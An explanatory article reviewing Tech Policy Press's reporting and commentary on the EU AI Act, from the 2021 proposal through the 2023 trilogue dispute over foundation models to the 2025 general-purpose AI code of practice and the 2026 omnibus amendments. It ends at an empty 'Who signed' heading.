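# Tech Policy Press on the EU AI Act: reporting and commentary from the proposal to the 2026 amendments

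## What is Tech Policy Press, and what must a reader know about the AI Act to follow its coverage?

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. It publishes news reports, explanatory articles, opinion pieces and a podcast, and outside contributors write much of it. One of its subjects is the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sets stricter rules for AI systems whose use could do more harm, and it bans a few uses altogether. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before its main requirements for high-risk systems had begun to apply.

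### The organisation and its funders

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and, according to the outlet, provided most of its early money, with small donations from individuals. Hendrix had run NYC Media Lab and spent over a decade at *The Economist*. Jones is a technology entrepreneur and former corporate lawyer. According to the Strauss Center's *Bryan Jones* profile, he also chairs Stand Up Republic, which campaigns for government reform in the United States. The outlet's legal entity is a Texas nonprofit called Protego Press, a name that still appears in tax records and on grant pages. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* page gives 2020 as the founding year, while Intellispect, a site that republishes US tax filings, gives 2019. The nonprofit was probably founded in 2019 and the publication in 2020.

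The outlet's stated aim is to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy" through journalism, analysis and public discussion. Its list of concerns starts with the concentration of power and includes labour, privacy, surveillance, discrimination and elections. People who share this aim could still find the AI Act too weak, badly designed or about right. But the aim affects which questions are likely to come up, so readers can expect more about rights and corporate power than about a lift manufacturer's compliance costs.

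Hendrix is chief executive and editor. Solana Larsen, formerly of Mozilla and Global Voices, became managing editor in August 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*). Ramsha Jahangir is deputy editor, Ashley Faler is assistant editor, and Dean Jackson, Amber Sinha and Mark Scott are contributing editors. Several of them know Europe first-hand. Larsen lives in Berlin. Jahangir, who joined full-time in January 2025, lives partly in Amsterdam (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*). Scott was chief technology correspondent at *Politico* and has studied how EU social media rules work on the largest platforms.

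Grants pay for most of Tech Policy Press's work. The table lists the funders that the outlet names for each year up to 2025, with amounts where the funder has published them. It also includes a 2026 grant listed on MacArthur's page.

| Year | Grants and donations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on encrypted messaging apps); Knight Foundation; an Emerson Collective fellowship for Hendrix |
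| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation ($300,000 over two years); Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation ($150,000 over two years); Silicon Valley Community Foundation; DuckDuckGo |
| 2025 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Omidyar Network; DuckDuckGo |
| 2026 | MacArthur Foundation ($600,000 over three years) |

Most of these are private foundations. Reset.tech is a nonprofit that works on digital threats to democracy, and DuckDuckGo, a search company, is the only technology firm on the list. The Ford Foundation approved its grant in July 2024 for the two years to August 2026, so its second appearance in the table is probably the same grant. The same may be true of MacArthur's.

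MacArthur, which has increased its support from $150,000 to $200,000 a year, funds Tech Policy Press partly for its work on AI. The foundation described AI governance as "a key issue animating the organization's work" in 2024, and in 2026 it tied the new award to the outlet's growing work on AI. Both grants are for general operations, so the editors choose which articles to publish.

The organisation is small but has expanded quickly. In 2023 it had three employees and revenue of $500,345, all from contributions. In 2024 revenue reached about $1.4 million, against expenses of about $838,500, according to Impala's *PROTEGO PRESS*, another compilation of tax data. The 2023 filing reports more than 500 articles and podcasts, and *Top 30 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2025* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) gives a total of over 1,100 posts for 2025. Only one of the 30 pieces, Jahangir's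 November article on the EU's retreat from its own privacy and AI rules, is mainly about EU law, and it ranked twentieth. Most of the others concern the United States.

### How an article gets published

Tech Policy Press labels most of its articles News, Analysis or Perspective. News articles are reporting. According to the outlet's contributor guidelines, an Analysis explains a policy debate, a law or a piece of research and why it matters, while a Perspective takes a position on "what should or shouldn't be happening". If an Analysis describes a duty that the AI Act places on companies, readers can check the description against the text of the Act. If a Perspective calls the same duty too weak, they can use the text to check whether the author has described the duty correctly, but whether it is too weak is a matter of argument. The labels are only rough guides, however. For example, Hendrix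 and Lennett's list of most-read articles ran as a Perspective.

The podcast had 86 episodes in 2025, according to *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025* (Hendrix, 2025). Using it as a source takes more care, because guests cannot link to sources as they speak and may be describing a draft that lawmakers later changed.

Outside contributors are unpaid, although the outlet's fellows, of whom there have been 25 since 2023, receive a stipend. People who write about a technical European law for free usually have another reason to do so, such as research to publicise, a legal practice, or an employer that wants the law changed. They often know the subject best, but these other motives make the author's job the first thing to check. The outlet asks every contributor for a two- or three-sentence biography.

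Articles are typically 800 to 1,500 words long, with links instead of footnotes. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, so a piece of that length can argue one point about a few provisions and will often leave out their exceptions. Editors may change a submission for accuracy, clarity, style and length, but this is a lighter check than academic peer review. The links are therefore worth following, especially where an author paraphrases the law. The guidelines also prohibit articles written wholly or largely by generative AI, but the editors concede that they cannot always detect such articles and that they rely on contributors' honesty.

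Tech Policy Press requires contributors to disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject, or that others could think bears on it, but a conflict does not necessarily stop publication. Contributors may disclose it either in the article or in their email to the editors, so an article with no disclosure line may still have an author with a conflict of interest that only the editors know about.

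Courtney Radsch sits on the outlet's board and directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against corporate monopoly. In *The AI Act and the Existential Risk Facing Journalism*, she welcomed the Act but called it insufficient. Her job at the institute helps to explain her argument, and a reader would want to know about the board seat too.

Tech Policy Press also states, on its pages for readers and for contributors, that opinions belong to their authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the publication, its board or its staff. A citation of a guest article should therefore nearly always name the author instead of saying "Tech Policy Press argued". The articles are still not a neutral sample of opinion, because the editors receive far more submissions than they can publish, choose among them at their own discretion, and favour pieces tied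 to current news.

Shared funders raise a similar difficulty. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that it occasionally publishes people whose organisations share its funders, and says these relationships play no part in its editorial decisions. It does not promise to label such articles, so readers who want to identify them have to compare the table above with the funders of the author's employer. A match alone means little, because a handful of foundations support much of the nonprofit work on technology policy. It matters more when several guest authors make the same case and their organisations all draw on the same few foundations, because their agreement then counts for less than it seems to.

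### What the Act regulates

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It also covers companies based elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU, which is one reason an American publication would follow it.

Its basic method is to sort uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission gives examples of each:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these uses. One is social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
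- High risk: the Act allows these uses under strict requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example.
- Transparency risk: people must be told what they are dealing with. A chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no rules. Spam filters belong here, as do most AI systems now in use in the EU.

The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence act*, calls the third level "limited risk", and articles use both names.

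Most of the argument over the Act concerns the high-risk level. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must assess its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The two kinds of high-risk system now have different deadlines, so an article about "the high-risk rules" may be right about only one of them.

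Classification by use does not easily fit a model that can do almost anything. In 2023 the European Parliament used the term "foundation model" for a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for roughly the same thing. Under rules that lawmakers added during the negotiations, the provider of a GPAI model has duties whatever the model's eventual use. All such providers have duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* explainer names GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as one that might qualify. A model is distinct from a system built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-4 was one of the models behind it.

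### How the EU makes and changes such a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law such as the AI Act. Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each decide what they want to change. (The European Council, made up of heads of state or government, is a separate body that does not vote on laws.) Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then settle the final text with the Commission in a series of talks called a trilogue. The talks are closed, so reporting on them depends heavily on leaked drafts and on what participants choose to tell journalists.

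A deal in trilogue is provisional until Parliament and the Council each adopt the text. For the original Act, this took months. Negotiators agreed in December 2023, Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In an article from 2024, a statement that the EU had "passed" the Act could therefore refer to any of several dates. The 2026 amendments, known as the AI omnibus, went faster. National ambassadors approved the deal within a week, as Agence Europe reported in *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June.

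After adoption, the Commission helps enforce the Act through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities do much of the remaining enforcement.

### The dates that the coverage follows

Official pages go out of date too. Parliament's explainer still lists the high-risk rules as starting 36 months after the Act entered into force, in August 2027, but the omnibus has replaced that deadline. The dates below follow the Commission's current timeline and the Council's chronology unless another source is cited.

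- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal, as the Library of Congress recorded in *European Union* (2021).
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating position, with duties for foundation models. The Council's chronology has no entry for this vote and goes from the Council's own position, of 6 December 2022, straight to the final deal.
- 9 December 2023: after three days of talks, negotiators reach a provisional agreement.
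- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force. Its first bans apply from 2 February 2025.
- July 2025: the Commission publishes the code of practice, a voluntary document by independent experts that GPAI providers can follow to show that they comply.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI providers begin to apply.
- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the AI omnibus.
- 7 May 2026: Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement on the omnibus, which the European Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendments enter into force on 27 July.
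- 2 August 2026: the Act becomes generally applicable, and the AI Office can enforce the GPAI rules. The high-risk rules wait until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

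## How did Tech Policy Press cover the negotiations and the dispute over foundation models?

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for models that could serve almost any use. Much of what Tech Policy Press published during the negotiations concerns how lawmakers filled that gap, and whether the duties should fall on the company that develops a model or the firms that build products with it. Four pieces from 2023 cover most of this debate, and a 2021 interview and another 2023 article add to them. None of the pieces examined here dates from 2022 or covers the final votes of 2024.

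### From the proposal to Parliament's vote

In *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix (2021) interviewed Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, on the day of the proposal. Calo was struck that the banned uses were mostly digital harms, such as manipulation and indiscriminate surveillance, because American law reacts most strongly to physical injury. They did not discuss general-purpose models. Calo was "highly skeptical" of the broad complaint that the law would hurt innovation. He had more sympathy for the worry that compliance costs would protect Google, Microsoft and Facebook from smaller rivals, but he pointed out that lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying duties only to companies above a certain size. Lawmakers later did something similar for general-purpose models. Calo also mistakenly said that member states would have to enact the law, which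 is true of an EU directive but not of a regulation like the AI Act.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) covered a policy brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and other organisations, which had more than 50 signatories. The researchers wanted the Act to cover the development of general-purpose AI as well as its use. They argued that developers choose the data and the design, and that firms at the end of the chain cannot fix every fault that results. They also argued that developers should not be able to pass on their responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Hendrix that the discussions behind the brief had begun before ChatGPT, and that general-purpose AI included facial recognition services as well as chatbots.

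The article is less reliable on procedure. It describes the trilogue as under way in April, two months before Parliament had a negotiating position, and names the European Council as a participant instead of the Council of the EU.

Ben Lennett, then the outlet's managing editor, took up the same problem in May in *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?* (Lennett, 2023), and updated the article after Parliament's vote of 14 June. He called the Act's risk-based approach prudent but thought that products like ChatGPT "may have exposed a flaw" in it, because they have no fixed purpose. He was fairly optimistic, because Parliament had already responded with amendments that required developers to assess and reduce risks, register their models and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had used for training. Other laws could help too, as Italy had already used EU data protection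 law to make OpenAI change ChatGPT.

The updated article describes Parliament's amendments as if they were settled law. Lennett writes that the Act "now categorizes" the recommender systems of very large platforms, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, as high-risk. That was only Parliament's negotiating position, and negotiators dropped it in December. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi explained to Hendrix in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (2023) that they did so because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already covered those systems. SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) lists recommender systems under minimal risk. Lennett promised further updates, but the article's log stops at 14 June 2023, and it still describes these systems as high-risk.

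### Dunlop's proposals and what became of them

In *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, published on 1 October, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research institute on AI and data. Dunlop had just written a briefing with recommendations for the negotiators, so he was arguing for a position as well as explaining the law.

Dunlop gave the best practical explanation in these pieces of why regulating only the uses of AI was not enough. The Commission had expected to regulate a general-purpose model once a company deployed it for a high-risk purpose, when that company would have to meet the Act's requirements, including those on data. But a small firm that builds on someone else's model may have no access to the training data and so be unable to correct it. Dunlop therefore wanted to divide the duties between the developer and the deployer. The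 adopted Act does so. Article 53 requires model providers to give technical information to the firms that build on their models.

Dunlop also called for a central AI office. The original plan was to set up a board of national experts and leave enforcement mainly to national regulators. He argued that this arrangement had worked poorly for data protection and that smaller countries lacked the technical staff. Lawmakers created the AI Office but did not adopt his proposal to fund it through fees on developers. He also hoped such an office would learn from the companies it oversees, and this has begun to happen. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in regular contact with the office and has briefed the Commission on one model's cyber capabilities.

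Dunlop had less success with open-source models, which developers release for others to download and modify. He opposed a broad exemption for them, citing Llama 2, which Meta called open source and had strong commercial reasons to give away. He argued that if the law exempted it, other firms would build on a model that had met none of the safety requirements. He called his position precautionary and was willing to relax it later for projects of real public benefit. The adopted Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

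Dunlop also lost the argument about filters. The Commission's proposal treated any system in a listed sensitive area as high-risk, but the Council and Parliament each wanted a filter that would exempt some of them. The Council's version, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) described as an extra layer of classification, would have spared systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Dunlop objected that developers and deployers would be able to exempt themselves. The December deal kept a filter. Fortune (2023) reported that a trade association whose members include Google and Meta welcomed the chance for developers to "demonstrate that a system does not pose a high risk". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, criticised the same provision in comments to DIGIT because companies assess themselves. Article 6 allows the exception only in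 cases such as narrow procedural tasks, and never for systems that profile people.

Dunlop's last proposal was to let people affected by AI decisions, such as rejected job applicants, complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation. The Commission's text dealt with providers and deployers and gave those affected no rights of their own. The adopted Act includes both rights, and the European Parliament listed them among the main points of its press release on the final vote. Dunlop had also counted on a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation, but the Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025.

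### How lawmakers rewrote the rules for general-purpose models

For the drafting history, the most useful piece is by Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, published on 29 November. Benedikt Kohn was an associate and Lennart van Neerven a paralegal at the law firm Taylor Wessing. Much of the early drafting took place under the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months. They describe these steps:

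- **Late 2021, Slovenian presidency.** A new Article 52a stated that the Act did not cover general-purpose AI as such. Duties arose only when someone sold or used it for a purpose that the Act regulated.
- **First half of 2022, French presidency.** Some duties would apply to general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one.
- **Second half of 2022, Czech presidency.** General-purpose AI of that kind would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.
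- **June 2023, Parliament.** Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" and set duties for every such model, whatever its use.
- **24 October 2023, trilogue.** Negotiators moved towards tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules.
- **5 November 2023, Spanish presidency.** A draft required documentation and proof of copyright compliance from all providers. Those with the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.
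- **9 November 2023, Council working group.** Germany, France and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.
- **19 November 2023, Commission compromise.** The tiers survived in a weaker form. "General-purpose AI model" replaced "foundation model", computing power became the initial measure of systemic risk, and the text provided for voluntary codes of practice. It did not mention sanctions.

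The Council was more cautious than Kohn and van Neerven suggest in their summary of the Czech step. Under the position it adopted in December 2022, the high-risk rules did not apply directly to general-purpose AI. The Commission would first have to carry out an impact assessment and then specify in a further legal act how the rules should apply (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022).

According to a note above the article, it draws on an analysis from Taylor Wessing's website. The two versions are nearly identical apart from updates and small edits, but one edit affects the meaning. The original uses the words "they argue" to attribute to the European companies the view that regulation would hold back European AI providers. The Tech Policy Press version drops those words and states as fact that regulation would slow Europe's attempt to catch up. The next sentence begins "In this view", so a careful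 reader can work out whose opinion it is, but someone quoting the line alone would probably attribute it to the two lawyers.

### Should the law regulate models or only their uses?

Kohn and van Neerven report the companies' fears but say little about what the three governments proposed. Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which they circulated on 18 November according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They supported the Act as a whole and described it as a law about applications of AI, where they thought the risks lay. They opposed tiers and "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

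Their alternative was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes a model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its size, intended use and results of bias and security tests. A public body could check the cards and would publish suspected violations. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem.

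Mistral, a French start-up that develops models, made a similar argument. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2023). He compared a model to the programming language C, since governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he concluded that those who build applications are responsible for safety.

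The comparison fits deliberate misuse, where the person who writes the malware is clearly to blame, better than it fits faults that come with the model. If a developer trains a model on biased data, a recruitment firm that builds on it may discriminate without intending to or knowing why. Dunlop made this point about data, and the governments' paper only partly addresses it. The recruitment firm could learn about known biases from a model card, but at first the developer would face no penalty for leaving them out.

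Critics of the paper concentrated on enforcement. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in terms and argued that companies would avoid the cost of transparency unless the law required it. Open Future, a think tank that supports open-source AI, favoured tiered rules, with basic documentation for everyone and more for large commercial providers, because it thought independent open-source developers could never have met Parliament's original requirements. Tiers would have addressed much of the governments' concern about smaller companies while keeping the rules binding.

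The two sides also disagreed about cost. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association that backed the three governments, cited Commission data according to which a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply for a single AI product. On the other side, Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* cited a study that put compliance at about 1% of development costs for a model somewhat below the most advanced. The first figure measures the burden on a firm that sells a product, while the second measures the burden on a model's developer. Lighter duties for developers would not reduce the first figure, and could increase it if product makers had to run checks that the developer had skipped.

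Parliament's negotiators wanted binding rules in the Act itself. On 15 November Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, suggested that moving the rules into later implementing measures might end the deadlock, but told Agence Europe this was not the outcome he wanted.

### The December deal

Hendrix interviewed Luca Bertuzzi on 9 December, just after negotiators finished 36 hours of talks. Bertuzzi was technology editor at Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU affairs, and had followed the Act since it was proposed. He had seen some of the working texts, but no complete text existed yet.

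The three governments had failed to stop binding rules. Bertuzzi described the two tiers of duties that are now in the Act but did not give the threshold between them. Verfassungsblog reported that month that a model falls into the upper tier by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 51 of the adopted Act contains this threshold and allows the Commission to change it. This was a compromise between the positions that Kohn and van Neerven had reported in November, when Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act and the Council wanted the Commission to set them later.

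In December 2023 the threshold covered very few models, probably GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. The Verfassungsblog essay described the rules for models below the threshold as far too weak. It also questioned the use of computing power as a measure. Two days after the deal, Mistral released a fairly small model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests.

Bertuzzi attributed much of the French and German resistance to Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. He thought the large American companies had such a poor reputation in Brussels that their lobbying tended to unite politicians against them, and that national governments were more powerful lobbyists. One of Mistral's co-founders was a former French state secretary with direct access to President Macron. Bertuzzi did not say how he knew that Mistral had shaped the French position, but Kohn and van Neerven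 also wrote that the governments had acted under pressure from national AI companies. The deal placed few demands on Mistral at first because its models were well below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that by March 2025 Mensch was calling the regulation premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state".

Much of the interview dealt with the police. Member states had resisted limits on law enforcement throughout the talks, and Bertuzzi listed what they had won. The deal banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not its use by police and border guards, which Parliament had also wanted to ban. The ban on predictive policing covered predictions about individuals and left police free to analyse crime patterns. Police could use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as preventing an attack or finding a kidnapping victim. They would register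 their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

Bertuzzi expected similar conditions for live facial recognition and for searches of recorded footage. Otherwise, he pointed out, police could wait a minute and search the recording. The adopted Act instead bans live use outside the listed purposes (Article 5) but lets police search recordings for a suspect in any criminal offence, subject to authorisation (Article 26). ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* concluded that the final Act put industry, security services and law enforcement ahead of the rule of law.

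The fines changed as well, as Bertuzzi had warned they might. He said that a company using a banned application would face a minimum fine of €35 million, rising to 6.5% of its worldwide turnover. Article 99 instead sets a maximum of €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher, as WilmerHale's *The European Parliament Adopts the AI Act* (2024) also reports. A regulator could therefore fine a company with a turnover of €1 billion up to €70 million, or much less than €35 million. Bertuzzi also gave €15 million as the minimum for breaches of the high-risk rules, but it too is part of a maximum. Hendrix's April 2023 article gives €30 million or 6%, from an earlier stage of the law.

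Bertuzzi called the text "a moving target" and thought there was still a small chance that France and Germany would block it. Ministers from both countries had said earlier that week that it was not ready. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, which ended fears that it would be blocked, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, as DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) reported.

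## How did Tech Policy Press cover the code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The December 2023 deal gave providers of general-purpose models binding duties but little instruction on how to meet them. Article 53 of the adopted Act sets duties for all these providers, and Article 55 adds more for those whose models pose systemic risk. Lawmakers left a code of practice to specify how much documentation is enough and which risks count. The think tank interface traced this choice to a common problem in regulating fast-moving technology, where very specific rules go out of date before they apply and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

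Drafting began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined four working groups. The independent experts who chaired the groups wrote the text and revised it after each round of comments. They released a second draft on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the final version, which came out on 10 July.

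Most of the 2025 pieces examined here are opinion, and several of the writers had helped write the Act or taken part in drafting the code. They knew the subject well, but they were also defending positions they had argued for during the drafting.

### What the code asks of providers

The final code has 40 measures in three chapters, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records details of its training data, computing power and energy use, according to the law firm BCLP.

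Five of the measures deal with copyright. Among other things, signatories keep a copyright policy, let their web crawlers copy only works they can lawfully access, and respect notices from rights-holders who opt out. Rights-holders had wanted strict technical measures, while providers wanted more freedom.

The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. These companies maintain a framework for assessing risks, document how they reduce them, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that these reports are not public. The final version is less demanding than the drafts. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, found that the drafters had cut much of the detail on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

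### The dispute over fundamental rights

The first critic in these pieces, Anda Bologa, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thought the code too burdensome. In *Navigating Europe's AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out*, Bologa (2025) argued that the second draft might suit a global company with lawyers on retainer but would worry the typical European business. Much of her evidence concerns firms that use AI, such as the finding that only 8% of European businesses did so in 2023, but the code places no duties on those firms. Her worry applies better to firms that retrain someone else's model, because at the time they could not tell whether they would count as providers. She also wrote that the February 2025 rules banned "facial recognition systems and other high-risk AI systems". That overstates the bans, which cover only some uses of facial recognition and leave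 high-risk systems legal.

Six weeks later, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) made the opposite complaint in the outlet, arguing that the third draft undermined the Act. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works on equity and data at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. David Evan Harris is a public scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Both were members of the drafting groups. Laura Caroli, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had helped to write the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament.

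They objected to how the draft split the risks for providers to assess into a compulsory list and an optional one. The compulsory list had four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The optional list included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes and discrimination, which the previous draft had made compulsory.

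Whether the drafters could do this depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3 defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As the three authors understood it, the drafters relied on the first part of the definition and reasoned that harms to human rights do not mainly come from advanced capabilities.

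The authors answered first by citing a letter from the Act's lead negotiators, who maintained that a risk can also be systemic because a model is very widely used. Second, they cited Recital 110, the part of the Act's preamble that explains systemic risk. They wrote that lawmakers had taken it almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 and which names bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

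Both readings have some support in the text. Small and old models discriminate too, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to advanced capabilities. But if that settled the question, lawmakers would have had little reason to put fundamental rights in the definition. The draft arranged its optional list under the definition's headings: public health, safety and public security; fundamental rights; and society as a whole. This suggests that the drafters had made optional most of what the Act itself names, a point the article could have developed further.

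They also blamed corporate pressure, but with less evidence. They report that an unnamed participant at a workshop for civil society said Europe needed lighter requirements to avoid missing out on AI innovation. Industry had lobbied for a narrower code. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, had argued that the first draft went beyond the Act and placed a disproportionate burden on American companies. Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have played a part, since the Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules. According to the biography below the article, Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years, so the letter is not independent support for her view.

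The final code partly reversed that change. An appendix to the safety chapter lists fundamental rights among five types of risk that signatories must consider, with discrimination and privacy as examples. Each provider then decides which of those risks are systemic for its own model, and one of the tests is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Only the four risks from the draft's compulsory list count as systemic in every case. A company must now consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that the rest of the chapter does not apply to that risk.

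### Does following the code prove compliance?

The March article wrongly states that developers who follow the code receive a "presumption of compliance" with the Act. Article 53 reserves that benefit for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company meets such a standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Until a standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still judge whether they have succeeded. Article 56, which deals with codes, does not mention a presumption.

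The law firm DLA Piper (2025) made the same point when the final code appeared. A recital in the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since confirmed it, stating that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The mistake makes the gap in the draft look more serious than it was. A presumption would have let a company leave discrimination out of its assessment and still count as compliant, but there was none, so the duty in Article 55 covers every systemic risk, whether or not the code lists it.

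CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported that the Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 finding the code adequate. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*.

### The companies and the final text

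By the summer the argument had moved from the content of the code to the companies' influence over it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. They thought the Commission had weakened its own position by treating signatures as the measure of success, because companies could then threaten not to sign.

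Nemitz and Oueslati proposed that the Commission adopt the code without the companies. Article 56 then allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, but the omnibus deleted that power in July 2026. They were less accurate in saying that the Commission would have to propose alternative rules if large companies stayed out. Under Article 56 it may set common rules if a code is late or inadequate, but a refusal to sign does not trigger them.

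Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, confirmed part of the complaint about access. They wrote that some workshops had admitted only model providers, which they found understandable, but that civil society groups had no equivalent. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the article discloses that the institute took part in the drafting. Caroli and Uuk argued mainly against companies' calls to postpone the rules, pointing out that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 and would apply with or without a code. The Commission released the final text of the code hours after their article appeared.

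Three days later Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who had moved to the regulatory news service MLex. He was the only guest, so listeners heard about the different camps from just one reporter. He thought civil society was "mildly happy" with the final text, rights-holders were not particularly happy, and model providers were the unhappiest. The last point is consistent with *AI Act* (2025), in which the technology industry association CCIA Europe complained of a "disproportionate burden".

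Bertuzzi argued mainly that a voluntary code could still put strong pressure on companies. The Commission needed signatures to show that the Act did not obstruct innovation, so it had offered signatories a grace period, at first only in private meetings. Companies that refused to sign would be on the "bad guys list". He thought the Commission could begin sending them requests for information in September 2025 and open full investigations a year later, though he doubted it would, given its cautious enforcement of other digital laws. He was right about when investigations could start, but the formal power to request information also began only in August 2026, so any earlier request would have had no legal force.

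Bertuzzi was also asked whether companies could sign only some of the chapters. He expected the Commission to allow this only as a last resort, because every major provider might then opt out of the copyright chapter, which would make it meaningless.

### Who signed

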